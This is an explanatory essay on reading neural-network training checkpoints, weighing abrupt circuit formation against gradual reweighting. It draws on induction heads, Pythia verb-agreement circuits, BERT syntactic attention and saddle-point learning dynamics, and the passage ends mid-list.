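# Abrupt Circuit Formation or Gradual Reweighting: How to Read Training Checkpoints

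## Training checkpoints and the two readings of them

A training checkpoint is a saved copy of a neural network's weights at one point during training. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Training consists of many small steps. At each step, a program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The new weights overwrite the old ones, so the earlier weights are lost unless someone saves copies. Researchers can load these copies in order, test each as if it were a finished network, and try to work out how the network's abilities arose.

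This work is called developmental interpretability. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the field's question as how a piece of a network's internal machinery formed, and which other pieces it competed with and replaced. But saying that one piece replaced another is already an interpretation. In some training runs, a new mechanism (any internal process by which a network produces a behaviour) seems to appear within a short window and take over. In others, several mechanisms seem to work side by side for a long time while their relative influence on the output shifts. The same checkpoints can often support either description, and which one a researcher chooses depends a good deal on what she measured and how often.

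### What researchers save and measure

Most of the evidence concerns language models, networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Much of it comes from Pythia, a family of public models built for this kind of research. All the models are trained on the same data in the same order, so a researcher can match each checkpoint to the exact text the model had been trained on by then (*Pythia*, 2023). Training runs for 143,000 steps of 1,024 text sequences each, with checkpoints saved at step 0, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps (*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, 2024). This gives 154 checkpoints per model, with roughly two billion tokens of training between consecutive regularly spaced ones.

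The easiest thing to measure on a checkpoint is its loss, which training reduces. For a language model, this is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Accuracy on a test is nearly as easy to measure, but somebody has to choose the test. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested whether Pythia models match a verb to its subject when another noun stands between them. After "The key to the cabinet", the model should give "is" a higher probability than "are", and after "The keys to the cabinet" the reverse. They gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. Up to step 512, the models always preferred the singular verb, and none got even 2% of the pairs right. If each sentence had been scored separately, the same models would have got about half right.

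Loss and accuracy measure only a model's outputs, and a finished model's outputs can hide much of how it developed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a period of training in which models score below chance on a task. In that period, a tendency to copy a repeated name already hurts performance, while the computation that later suppresses it is still weak. Someone who examined only the finished model would find the suppression but have little reason to suspect that the model had once scored below chance.

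### Heads, neurons, circuits

Looking inside requires some vocabulary. The language models in question are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token of the input and pass it up through a stack of layers. This running list is the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from other positions in the text to the current one, and neurons, which transform the information at a single position. Both kinds of component add their output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a sum:

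final state = input + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all neuron layers

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one term and let the rest of the network run. The terms added by later layers then change too, since those layers take the altered stream as input.

The model pythia-1b has 16 layers with 8 heads each, 128 in total, and about 131,000 neurons. Researchers label heads by layer and number, so L13 H7 is head 7 in layer 13. Each head has an attention pattern, a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much the head draws from each position. Comparing patterns across checkpoints can show when a head began to draw on, say, the subject of the sentence. The pattern alone doesn't show whether the model's output depends on the information the head draws from there.

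A circuit is a mechanism that researchers have traced to a specific set of connected components. In the fully trained pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues identified a circuit for verb agreement made up of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject strengthen the signal for singular or plural, and head L13 H7 carries it to the position where the model predicts the verb. Eight neurons there turn the signal into a preference for one verb form, though some of them push against the correct form. The circuit does not explain all of the behaviour, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit usually explains 60–80% of one.

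### Ablation, swapping and two formulas

Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it. Ablation switches off or neutralises the component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Activation swapping, which most papers call activation patching, replaces the component's output on one input with its output on another. Kendiukhov's example uses a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. If copying a single component's output from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris, that component has a causal role in recalling the city.

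Yao and colleagues turn the two interventions into percentages. Let G be the gap in log probability between the right and the wrong answer, averaged over many sentences:

G = log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

Necessity is the share of this gap that ablation destroys:

necessity = (G − G after ablation) / G

For sufficiency they take a pair of sentences that differ only in the subject's number. They run the model on one sentence and swap in the component's output from its partner. The question is how far the gap moves towards the value it has on the partner sentence, with the two verbs subtracted in the same order as before:

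sufficiency = (G − G after swapping) / (G − G on the partner sentence)

Their figures for L13 H7 serve as a worked example. On sentences of the key-and-cabinet type, the finished pythia-1b has G = 3.48, meaning the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Ablating the head lowers G to 1.15, or about three to one. The head's necessity is therefore (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48, or 67%. On the partner sentences G is −3.48, because the verb that was right is now wrong. Swapping only this head's output takes G from 3.48 to −1.25, so the model now favours "are" after "The key to the cabinet". The head's sufficiency is (3.48 + 1.25) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 68%.

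The two percentages agree here, but they need not. A component with a working backup can be sufficient without being very necessary. A component can also be necessary because it supplies some general precondition, even if it carries no information about the answer. Barez and colleagues also define "sufficient" more strictly, requiring a circuit to reproduce the behaviour while everything outside it runs on corrupted input, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

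Necessity can also fall below zero, which means the model does better without the component. This can happen to components that used to help. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) follows three heads in one layer on a single task. L7 H4 contributes early, L7 H5 is prominent at step 3,000, and L7 H2 still contributes at the end. By step 32,000, removing either L7 H4 or L7 H5 improves the result.

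### Two readings, three questions

On the abrupt-formation reading, a circuit appears in a short window and takes over from what came before. Its best-known exhibit is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. On the gradual-reweighting reading, several mechanisms coexist and their shares of influence shift over a long period; its main support comes from transformers that hold more than one strategy for the same task. Put like this, the two sound like rival answers to one question, but at least three are involved:

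- How fast did the change occur? A convenient measure is the transition width, the training time a quantity takes to go from 10% to 90% of its total change.
- Did the old mechanism disappear, or did it merely lose influence?
- Did the parts change suddenly, or only the whole? On the combined-parts view, components change smoothly and their joint effect appears suddenly.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose, for example, that two small networks, A and B, each train for 10,000 steps on prompts that call for a name mentioned earlier. Each network starts with a frequency mechanism, which favours the most common name in the training data, and later acquires a copying mechanism, which favours the name in the prompt. A conflict test uses prompts on which the two mechanisms give different answers. Assume that the mechanisms' effects on log probability add up, and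 that the gap in log probability between the two answers on any single prompt is within 0.3 of the average gap.

In network A, the frequency mechanism pushes towards the common name with a constant strength of 3.0, while copying grows evenly from 0 at the first step to 6.0 at the last. In network B, neither mechanism changes until step 4,900. Over the next 200 steps, copying rises from 0 to 3.0 and the frequency mechanism falls from 3.0 to 0.

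| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at step 4,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy at step 6,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Transition width of copying | 8,000 steps | 160 steps |
| G at the end | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| G at the end, copying ablated | −3.0 | 0 |
| Necessity of copying | 200% | 100% |

Testing accuracy every 2,000 steps shows the same jump in both networks, and the finished models are equally confident. Only B fits the abrupt-formation reading on all three counts. Accuracy in A also changes fast, with a transition width of 800 steps, but copying grew smoothly throughout and eventually outgrew the frequency mechanism, which never weakened. When copying is ablated, A goes back to preferring the common name, while B has no preference left. A necessity above 100% means that another mechanism still favors the other answer.

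Real models can be just as mixed. In pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found that agreement accuracy rose from under 2% at step 512 to 99% at step 2,000, within the first 2% of training. At that point, nearly all the information about the subject's number reached the verb through two heads, L15 H7 and L15 H2. By step 18,000, L13 H7 had become the most important head. The shift was gradual, with neurons that had fed L15 H7 going through a phase of mixed routing before most of them aligned with L13 H7. It was also incomplete, since L15 H2 remained as a weaker channel. The circuit therefore kept changing slowly after the behaviour had appeared quickly. Accuracy doesn't reveal this change. It ended slightly lower, at 94.8%, with the gap a little wider than before. This pattern isn't unique to pythia-1b. The team also examined ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m, and no model had the same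 three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end.

### An older version of the dispute

Psychologists had a similar argument about children. Jean Piaget held that thinking develops through four stages, each different in kind from the one before. In *Emerging Minds*, the psychologist Robert Siegler calls this the staircase picture, in which a child thinks in one way for a long time and then moves suddenly to the next. He prefers the image of overlapping waves, in which each wave is a strategy and a child uses several at once. Time's *Learning Doesn't Work Like a Staircase* (2014) quotes his description of development as "a gradual ebbing and flowing of the frequencies of alternative ways of thinking". He adds that new approaches also arrive and old ones drop out. In Noba's teaching module *Cognitive Development in Childhood*, Siegler writes that whether development is continuous "depends on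 how you look at it and how often you look." He gives the example of infants learning that hidden objects still exist. On Piaget's original task, babies go quite quickly from ignoring a hidden toy to reaching for it, towards the end of their first year. Tests with shorter delays show the ability developing more gradually, with babies retrieving the toy after a wait of up to two seconds at six months and up to four at seven months. Siegler's remedy was to observe more often. *A Solution to the Measurement Problem in the Idiographic Approach* lists the requirements of his "microgenetic" method, which include observations that span the whole change and are frequent relative to its speed. Checkpoints have to meet the same requirements, but they have the advantage that a researcher can switch off a network's strategy and see what is left.

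### Why the answer matters

Developers would like to predict a model's capabilities before they appear. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that studying training as it unfolds would let developers step in early, for example by changing the data before a model has firmly memorised sensitive text. How much warning they get depends on how mechanisms form. Barez and colleagues point out that if a capability can appear after a little extra training, behavioural tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. Where a mechanism builds up well before the behaviour changes, internal measurements could give a warning. So far, nearly all the evidence for such warnings is retrospective, because researchers dissect the finished mechanism and then look for it in earlier checkpoints.

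In the invented examples, an inspector who checked network A every 2,000 steps would find copying at a strength of 1.2 and then 2.4 before accuracy changed at all. The same schedule would provide no warning of the transition in network B, whatever the inspector measured, because the whole transition happens between two checks. If the developers wanted to remove the frequency mechanism, network A would be more worrying, because anything that later weakened copying would bring the old behaviour back.

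## The case for abrupt formation

Network B is hypothetical, but researchers who favour the abrupt-formation reading think many real networks develop in much the same way. Their main example is the induction circuit, which is simple enough to follow step by step.

### How the induction circuit works

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, continues for a while, and then reaches A again. The circuit predicts that B will come next. In the version that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe for small models, this takes two attention heads in different layers:

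1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and writes what it finds into the residual stream. At B, the stream now holds the information that the preceding token was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head looks for a match. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one. At the second A, the query encodes "A", and the key at B encodes "preceded by A". The two match, so the head attends to B.
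3. The induction head copies what it finds there, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

A single layer can't do this because a head scores a pair of positions using only the information at those two positions. Before any head has run, the position of B contains no information about the preceding A.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for it on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice, where memorised word statistics don't help. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's first appearance (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to that earlier position.

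In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated how complete this description is by replacing the heads' attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised ones. The idealised pattern for the previous-token head recovered 99% of the loss difference that ablating the head would cause. For the induction head, a simple version of the rule recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

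### Four changes in one window

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, one run each. The small ones had one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some with attention heads only. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

To measure in-context learning (using information in the prompt without changing the weights), they compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. A model that uses the extra text well should predict the later token better. Before the transition, the loss on the later token was lower by under 0.15 nats, the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Afterwards it was lower by about 0.4 nats, which makes the right token typically 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. The gap stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training and was about the same in small and large models.

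The jump took place between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which in large models is perhaps the first 1–2% of training. Four things happened in this window:

- The in-context learning score improved sharply.
- Induction heads formed, with prefix-matching scores that rose abruptly.
- The loss curve showed a small bump, a stretch of steeper improvement. It was the only place where the curve departed from its usual shape of steadily slowing progress.
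- The models' predictions began to change in a different direction. The team recorded each checkpoint's losses on 10,000 tokens and plotted the two main directions in which those losses varied. The path turned sharply in the window.

One-layer models, which can't form the circuit, showed none of the four.

The changes on individual tokens also look like the effect of induction heads. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

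The small models show much more clearly how closely the four signs coincide. The team saved a checkpoint of these models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens. Their transition came at 1–3 billion tokens, somewhat earlier than in the large models, and spans around 40 checkpoints. Each large model had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, at doubling intervals. At about a million tokens per step, these include checkpoints near 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so for most of the large models only one falls inside the transition window. The team acknowledges that coincidence at this resolution is weaker evidence.

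A scheduled change in the training settings could also cause a sudden shift. The team found none that matched the timing of the transition, although in the small models the learning rate was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the transition. Small models trained only on books went through the same transition.

### Moving the transition

Even if induction heads formed at exactly the same time as the improvement, that would not show that they caused it. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggest another explanation. A model may first learn to pass information between layers at this point, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

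So they changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key from the position before:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. In the sequence A B ... A, the key at B now contains some of A's key, so the second A can match it directly. The circuit therefore no longer needs a previous-token head and fits into one layer.

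If induction heads drive the transition, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through it, and deeper ones might do so earlier. As predicted, the one-layer smeared-key model acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never develop, and the two-layer model acquired it sooner than its unmodified version. Barez and colleagues explain that ablating a head in a finished model can't show that the circuit's formation caused the behaviour, whereas the smeared-key experiment intervenes on formation itself.

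Olsson and colleagues ran the experiment only on models with one and two layers. A smeared key also makes information about the previous token available for any purpose, so the result can't fully separate induction from other mechanisms that need the same information. The team concludes that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, which leaves open whether bigger models also use other mechanisms.

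The team filled part of the gap with more than 50,000 ablations on small models at many points in training. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. In small models with neurons, the ablations clearly showed that induction heads contribute, but the team calls the evidence that they are the main mechanism only suggestive, because single ablations can't separate the effects of interacting heads and neurons. The team had no ablations for the large models, so the case there rests on correlation, close examination of a few heads, and the resemblance between the curves of large and small models.

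### What later work kept and what it revised

These results date from 2022, and later work has largely supported the finding that induction heads appear suddenly. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) starts from this finding and studies what determines when the heads appear. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that Pythia's public checkpoints were too far apart to track how the heads form, so the researchers retrained a 14-million-parameter model and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The scores of the future induction heads rose while the other heads stayed inactive.

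Heads can change suddenly without a sudden change in the training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly throughout training. Influential samples from earlier or later stages worked well when the team moved them into the transition window, and the circuit kept developing even when the team masked 95% of the samples in the window. The team attributes the change to steady accumulation up to a threshold, followed by a spontaneous transition. Barez and colleagues also point to controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became induction-like and only their combined effect rose sharply.

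The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task a prompt's examples illustrate. Across 12 language models, they found that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in the larger models.

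Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the developmental claim directly by training a billion-parameter model with much less incentive to copy. They left a token out of the loss wherever a repeated pair of tokens made it predictable by induction, which removed 31.7% of the tokens. By step 5,000, the model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model that skipped the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so training on fewer tokens does not explain the drop.

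The team then tried 34 tasks whose answers a model can't simply copy from the prompt, such as giving "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. The model with suppressed copying averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, the suppressed model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. The two models acquired these abilities at about the same time, although the suppressed one never went through the usual phase change.

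Şahin and colleagues also recalculated the comparison of the 500th and 50th tokens, using only tokens that copying could not predict. The sudden improvement disappeared even in the ordinary model. This suggests that the abrupt change is mainly in copying, which the 2022 score measured as in-context learning in general. The main comparison used one run per condition, and the suppressed model still formed some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones. The evidence is enough to show that some in-context learning doesn't need the phase change, but not that induction heads contribute nothing to that learning.

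### Grammar in BERT

The other well-known early case involves BERT, a masked language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In trained BERT models, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. One might link a verb to its object, and another an adjective to its noun. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), they trained BERT models from scratch to see when it appears and whether it matters.

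They measured the structure by checking how often the best head for each grammatical relation attends most to the correct partner word. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. To locate a sudden change in either measure, they looked for the point where the curve bends upwards most sharply, which is where the gain over the next interval exceeds the gain over the last one by the most.

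All three of their runs showed a steep drop in the loss spanning 20,000–30,000 steps, with two breaks inside it. First the attention structure spiked and levelled off, and then, as the loss kept falling, BLiMP accuracy rose sharply. The internal change came before the change in behaviour, and both were quick. The breaks remained when the team replaced accuracy with continuous scores, and when they measured training progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by steps. This makes it less likely that the jumps came from a coarse score or from a stretch of unusually large steps.

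As with the smeared keys, the next move was to intervene in training. Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

new loss = original loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither break was clearly visible. BLiMP accuracy was 67% after 100,000 steps, compared with 74% in ordinary models, and 62% after 300,000 steps, compared with 75%. When the team made the structure form at other times, the break in grammatical ability still came after the structure formed.

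They conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical capabilities, but the figures support a weaker claim. Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP, so the suppressed models had roughly 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over chance at 100,000 steps, and about half at 300,000 steps, with wide error margins. They acknowledge that models eventually develop other ways to represent some of what suppression removed. More of the structure is also not always better. Rewarding it throughout training left BLiMP accuracy at 74% after 100,000 steps but raised the loss from 1.77 to 2.39.

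Across 25 separately trained BERT models, however, the strength of the structure in the finished model did not correlate with loss or BLiMP accuracy. This need not contradict the intervention, because a certain minimum of structure may be enough. In the runs that rewarded the structure, grammatical ability began to rise sharply before the structure had finished growing. But without a correlation across models, the causal case depends on the penalty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing attention between related words could also disturb something closely tied to the structure.

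### Three circuits in a row

Induction and grammar each show one transition, or two in close succession. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) describes a small problem on which a network goes through three stages, with a different circuit in each. Every prompt shows four items with their labels and then asks for the label of a fifth. The labels follow one of three hidden tasks, each with its own assignment of labels to 64 classes of item. The fifth item does not appear among the four examples, so the network can't copy its label and has to work out which task the examples come from.

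They used a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each. Its accuracy rose in jumps, with plateaus in between:

| Stage | Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 30–40% | Attends to the queried item | Attends to the queried item |
| Labels only | about 75% | Attends to the labels in the prompt | Attends to the queried item |
| Whole pairs | 100% | Joins each item to its label | Attends to the joined pairs |

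The first plateau occurs because a network that doesn't use the examples can narrow the item's label to three possibilities, one per task, but can do little better than guess among them.

It is less obvious how labels could help without the items they belong to. The answer is elimination. Take a simpler version with two tasks, in which every class has its own label and no class occurs twice in a prompt. The queried item has two candidate labels. If one of them already appears in the prompt, it belongs to some other item, so the other candidate must be right. With K classes and four examples, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the network has to guess:

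accuracy = 4/(K − 1) + ½ × [1 − 4/(K − 1)]

The formula predicts 79% accuracy for 8 classes and 56% for 32. Minegishi and colleagues trained networks restricted to the labels-only circuit and found almost identical accuracies. This is unusually good evidence because the description of the circuit predicts how well it performs as well as when it appears. The formula also explains why the middle stage vanished in networks with 128 or more classes, where knowing the labels hardly helps.

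To track the circuits, the team measured how much attention went to the queried item, to the labels, and from each label to its own item. These measures changed abruptly at the same points as accuracy. In a separate experiment, the team removed everything except one stage's circuit before training. Each of these networks levelled off at the accuracy of its stage, and the one that had the whole-pairs circuit from the start went straight to 100% accuracy. The slow part of ordinary training therefore seems to be finding the right attention pattern, since a network learns to use the pattern quickly once it is in place.

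The stages depend on the set-up. With a single task and prompts that contain the answer, the network forms an ordinary induction circuit in one jump. It also reaches full accuracy in one jump when each prompt has 16 or more examples. The team found similar attention patterns in GPT2-XL, a public language model, but they examined only the finished model, so this doesn't show how fast the patterns formed.

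### Speed and replacement

All this is good evidence that mechanisms can form quickly. The evidence that they replace what came before is much thinner.

There is even some evidence against it in the induction case. When Olsson and colleagues ablated heads other than induction heads in small models, the in-context learning score usually went up. Their explanation is that a model can often predict the same token in two ways, from general word statistics or by copying from the prompt, and damaging the first leaves more for the second to contribute. This requires the first to have still been working after induction heads formed. The induction circuit was added to the older mechanism and overrode its predictions in some cases, as in the "Mrs Potter" example.

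Chen and colleagues found that one strategy can keep another from forming. When they used a penalty to suppress the syntactic structure, an alternative strategy appeared at around step 6,000. It seems to rely more on the content of distant words than on the grammar of nearby ones. When they lifted the penalty earlier, at step 3,000, the syntactic structure still formed, sooner and more strongly than usual. The resulting models had a slightly lower loss than ordinary ones at 100,000 steps, but not at 300,000. When they kept the penalty on well after the alternative had appeared, the spike in syntactic structure never came. Lifting it while the alternative was still forming produced the worst models. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that strategies coexist and only trade influence, but they don't show a new mechanism driving out an established one.

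In the three-stage network, the first layer's query-only pattern is replaced by the labels-only pattern, which is then replaced by the joining of pairs. But with only one head per layer, a new attention pattern can hardly form without displacing the old one. Minegishi and colleagues repeated the experiment with two heads per layer. One head kept the query-only pattern to the end, while the other moved to the whole-pairs circuit, passing through something like the labels-only pattern at around step 30,000. Accuracy now rose smoothly. The team interprets this as circuits still forming suddenly, hidden by the smooth accuracy curve. The result fits equally well with early and late mechanisms working side by side, and in a run with four heads, two used the early mechanism and two the late one.

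Large models have many heads per layer, so the second version is probably the better guide to them. But a single head can still change its function. Yin and Steinhardt report that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change later in training. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. Even if it does, induction is not required, because Şahin and colleagues found that function-vector heads also developed in the model whose copying they had suppressed.

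## Why gradient descent can learn in steps

Gradient descent changes the weights only slightly at each step, so it isn't obvious why a network would make almost no progress for thousands of steps and then improve quickly. The standard explanation is that training passes close to a series of saddle points. Most of the theory concerns networks far simpler than a language model, but in the simplest of them the whole learning curve can be derived in a few lines of calculus.

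### Waiting beside a saddle

At a saddle, the gradient of the loss is zero, but the loss still falls in some direction. A mountain pass has this shape. The ground is level at the top, rises on two sides and drops on the other two. Gradient descent moves at a speed proportional to the slope, so it slows near a saddle.

The smallest network with a saddle has one input x and two weights in a row, a and b, so that its output is abx. If the right output is sx, with s positive, the loss is (up to a constant factor)

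L = ½(s − ab)²

The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a, so both are zero at a = b = 0. The loss falls if the two weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. The origin is therefore a saddle point, and a network with small initial weights starts close to it.

Near a saddle, gradient descent moves away along an unstable direction at a speed proportional to its displacement in that direction. A small initial displacement ε therefore grows as εe^(μt), where μ measures how strongly the loss curves downwards in that direction, and reaches a size of 1 after a time of about (1/μ) ln(1/ε). Displacements along stable directions shrink. If there are several unstable directions, the displacement along the one with the largest μ grows fastest. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of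 this result. It shows that the approximation holds for a time of order ln(1/ε) and that the weights line up with the most unstable direction, provided that one direction is strictly the most unstable. During the plateau, the long stretch in which the loss hardly falls, the displacement is therefore growing exponentially but is still too small to affect the output.

### The growth of one mode

The same calculation works for a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but its learning curve is far from straight because it multiplies its weights together.

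The correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data split into modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and its strength s (a singular value of the correlation matrix) says how strong the link is. Suppose that the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and of equal variance, and that the weights of both layers already line up with the modes. Then each mode trains independently, with the loss given above. For very small steps, gradient descent follows

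da/dt = b(s − ab)  and  db/dt = a(s − ab)

Let u = ab be the strength the network has learned so far. By the product rule,

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u)

If the two layers start balanced, with a = b, they stay equal, and a² + b² is simply 2u. This leaves

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because little error remains. The solution is a logistic curve, the S-shape familiar from population growth:

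u(t) = s / [1 + ((s − u₀)/u₀) e^(−2st)]

Here u₀ is the value at the start. The curve reaches half its final height when the term after the 1 has shrunk to 1, which gives

half-rise time = (1/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

The same term equals 9 when u is at 10% of its final value and 1/9 when u is at 90%. It has to shrink by a factor of 81 in between, so

transition width = ln(81)/(2s)

Smaller initial weights lengthen the wait but don't change the width, because the initial value u₀ appears in the first formula but not the second. Each tenfold reduction in u₀ adds ln(10)/(2s) to the wait.

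Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli pioneered this analysis in 2014, assuming that the weights already line up with the modes. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, show how this alignment can come about by itself. In their networks, one layer starts at zero and the other in random directions. With whitened inputs, the directions line up with the data in a time that doesn't depend on how small the initial weights are. The loss stays at its starting value throughout this phase, so a researcher who watched only the loss would miss it. The strengths of the modes grow only later.

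### A staircase or overlapping waves

For example, a network might have to learn two modes, a strong one with s = 3 and a weak one with s = 1. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so at a learning rate of 0.001, one unit is 1,000 steps. A mode's rise is its growth from 10% to 90% of its final value.

| | Strong mode (s = 3) | Weak mode (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Transition width | 0.7 | 2.2 |
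| Half-rise time, u₀ = 10⁻⁹ | 3.6 | 10.4 |
| Rise, u₀ = 10⁻⁹ | 3.3 to 4.0 | 9.3 to 11.5 |
| Half-rise time, u₀ = 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Rise, u₀ = 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0 to 2.2 |

With tiny initial weights, the loss falls in steps. It stays at 5.0, drops to 0.5 as the network learns the strong mode, stays there for more than five units of time, and then drops to zero. When the strong mode reaches 90%, the weak one has a strength of about three millionths. With u₀ = 0.1, the weak mode is already at about 40% by that point, so the two rises overlap and the loss falls smoothly. The weak mode's rise starts at 0 because 0.1 is already 10% of its final value. This second case looks much like Siegler's overlapping waves, although the two modes don't compete.

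The same equation, applied to the same data, therefore gives either picture, depending on the size of the initial weights. Even at u₀ = 10⁻⁹, the steps are not very steep, and each rise takes about a fifth as long as the wait before its midpoint. Reducing this to a twentieth would require a u₀ of about 10⁻³⁸. This is why theorists usually study the limit of initial weights approaching zero, and why Martin and colleagues ran one set of simulations with an initial scale of 10⁻⁴⁰.

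If a network has a great many modes of closely spaced strengths, the separate steps merge. Martin and colleagues prove that learning then becomes a continuous front that moves from the strongest modes to the weakest. A smooth loss curve in a large model is therefore equally compatible with many small steps and with none, so we can't test the theory in such a model from the loss curve alone.

### Solutions with few units

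Linear networks have modes, but it is less clear what the steps would consist of in other networks. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) propose that, across architectures, the network uses one or a few more units with each step. The kind of unit depends on the architecture. They call a solution simple if a network with few units could express it.

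| Network | Unit | A simpler solution has |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Hidden neuron | Lower rank, meaning fewer modes |
| ReLU (each neuron outputs zero for negative input) | Hidden neuron | Fewer kinks |
| Convolutional | Kernel, a small filter applied across the input | Fewer kernels |
| Self-attention | Attention head | Fewer heads |

A wide network contains the solutions of narrower ones. Suppose a network with one neuron has found the best solution it can. If we add a second neuron with the same input weights and divide the original output weight between the two, the wider network computes the same function. Its gradient is still zero, even though it could now do better. In a ReLU or linear network, the second neuron's input weights can also be a scaled copy of the first's. In many networks, the second neuron can have zero weights. Under mild conditions, these points are saddles, so the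 best solution for a small number of units becomes a point where a larger network's training can stall for a while.

Invariant manifolds connect these saddles. An invariant manifold is a set of weight settings that training can't leave once it is exactly on it. If two neurons have identical weights, for example, they receive identical gradients and stay identical for ever, so the network behaves as if it had one neuron fewer. A step then goes as follows:

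1. Training lingers near a saddle whose solution uses h units.
2. It escapes close to a manifold on which the network has h + 1 effective units.
3. It moves quickly along that manifold, and the loss drops.
4. It approaches the best solution with h + 1 units, which is usually another saddle.

Real training starts near these manifolds at best, never exactly on them. The theory must therefore explain why the escape follows a manifold with only one more unit, when it could bring in many units at once. Zhang and colleagues find two reasons, one in the data and one in the initial weights.

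In linear networks, the steps come from the data. All neurons grow together, but they grow fastest along the strongest mode, as in the worked example. In networks whose units respond to the square of their weights, including a simplified form of attention without the usual softmax normalisation, the steps come from the initial weights, because a unit that starts larger grows disproportionately fast. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.005, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still below 0.01, so the ratio between them has grown from two to one to about a hundred to one. The version published in 2026 adds that steps caused by the data produce low-rank weights, in which many units share a few directions, while steps caused by the initial weights produce sparse weights, in which only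 a few units contribute.

Because the two causes differ, the theory makes different predictions for the two kinds of network, and the team's simulations agree with them:

- Adding heads to the simplified attention network shortens the plateaus, because the largest initial values then lie closer together. Adding neurons to a linear network changes little.
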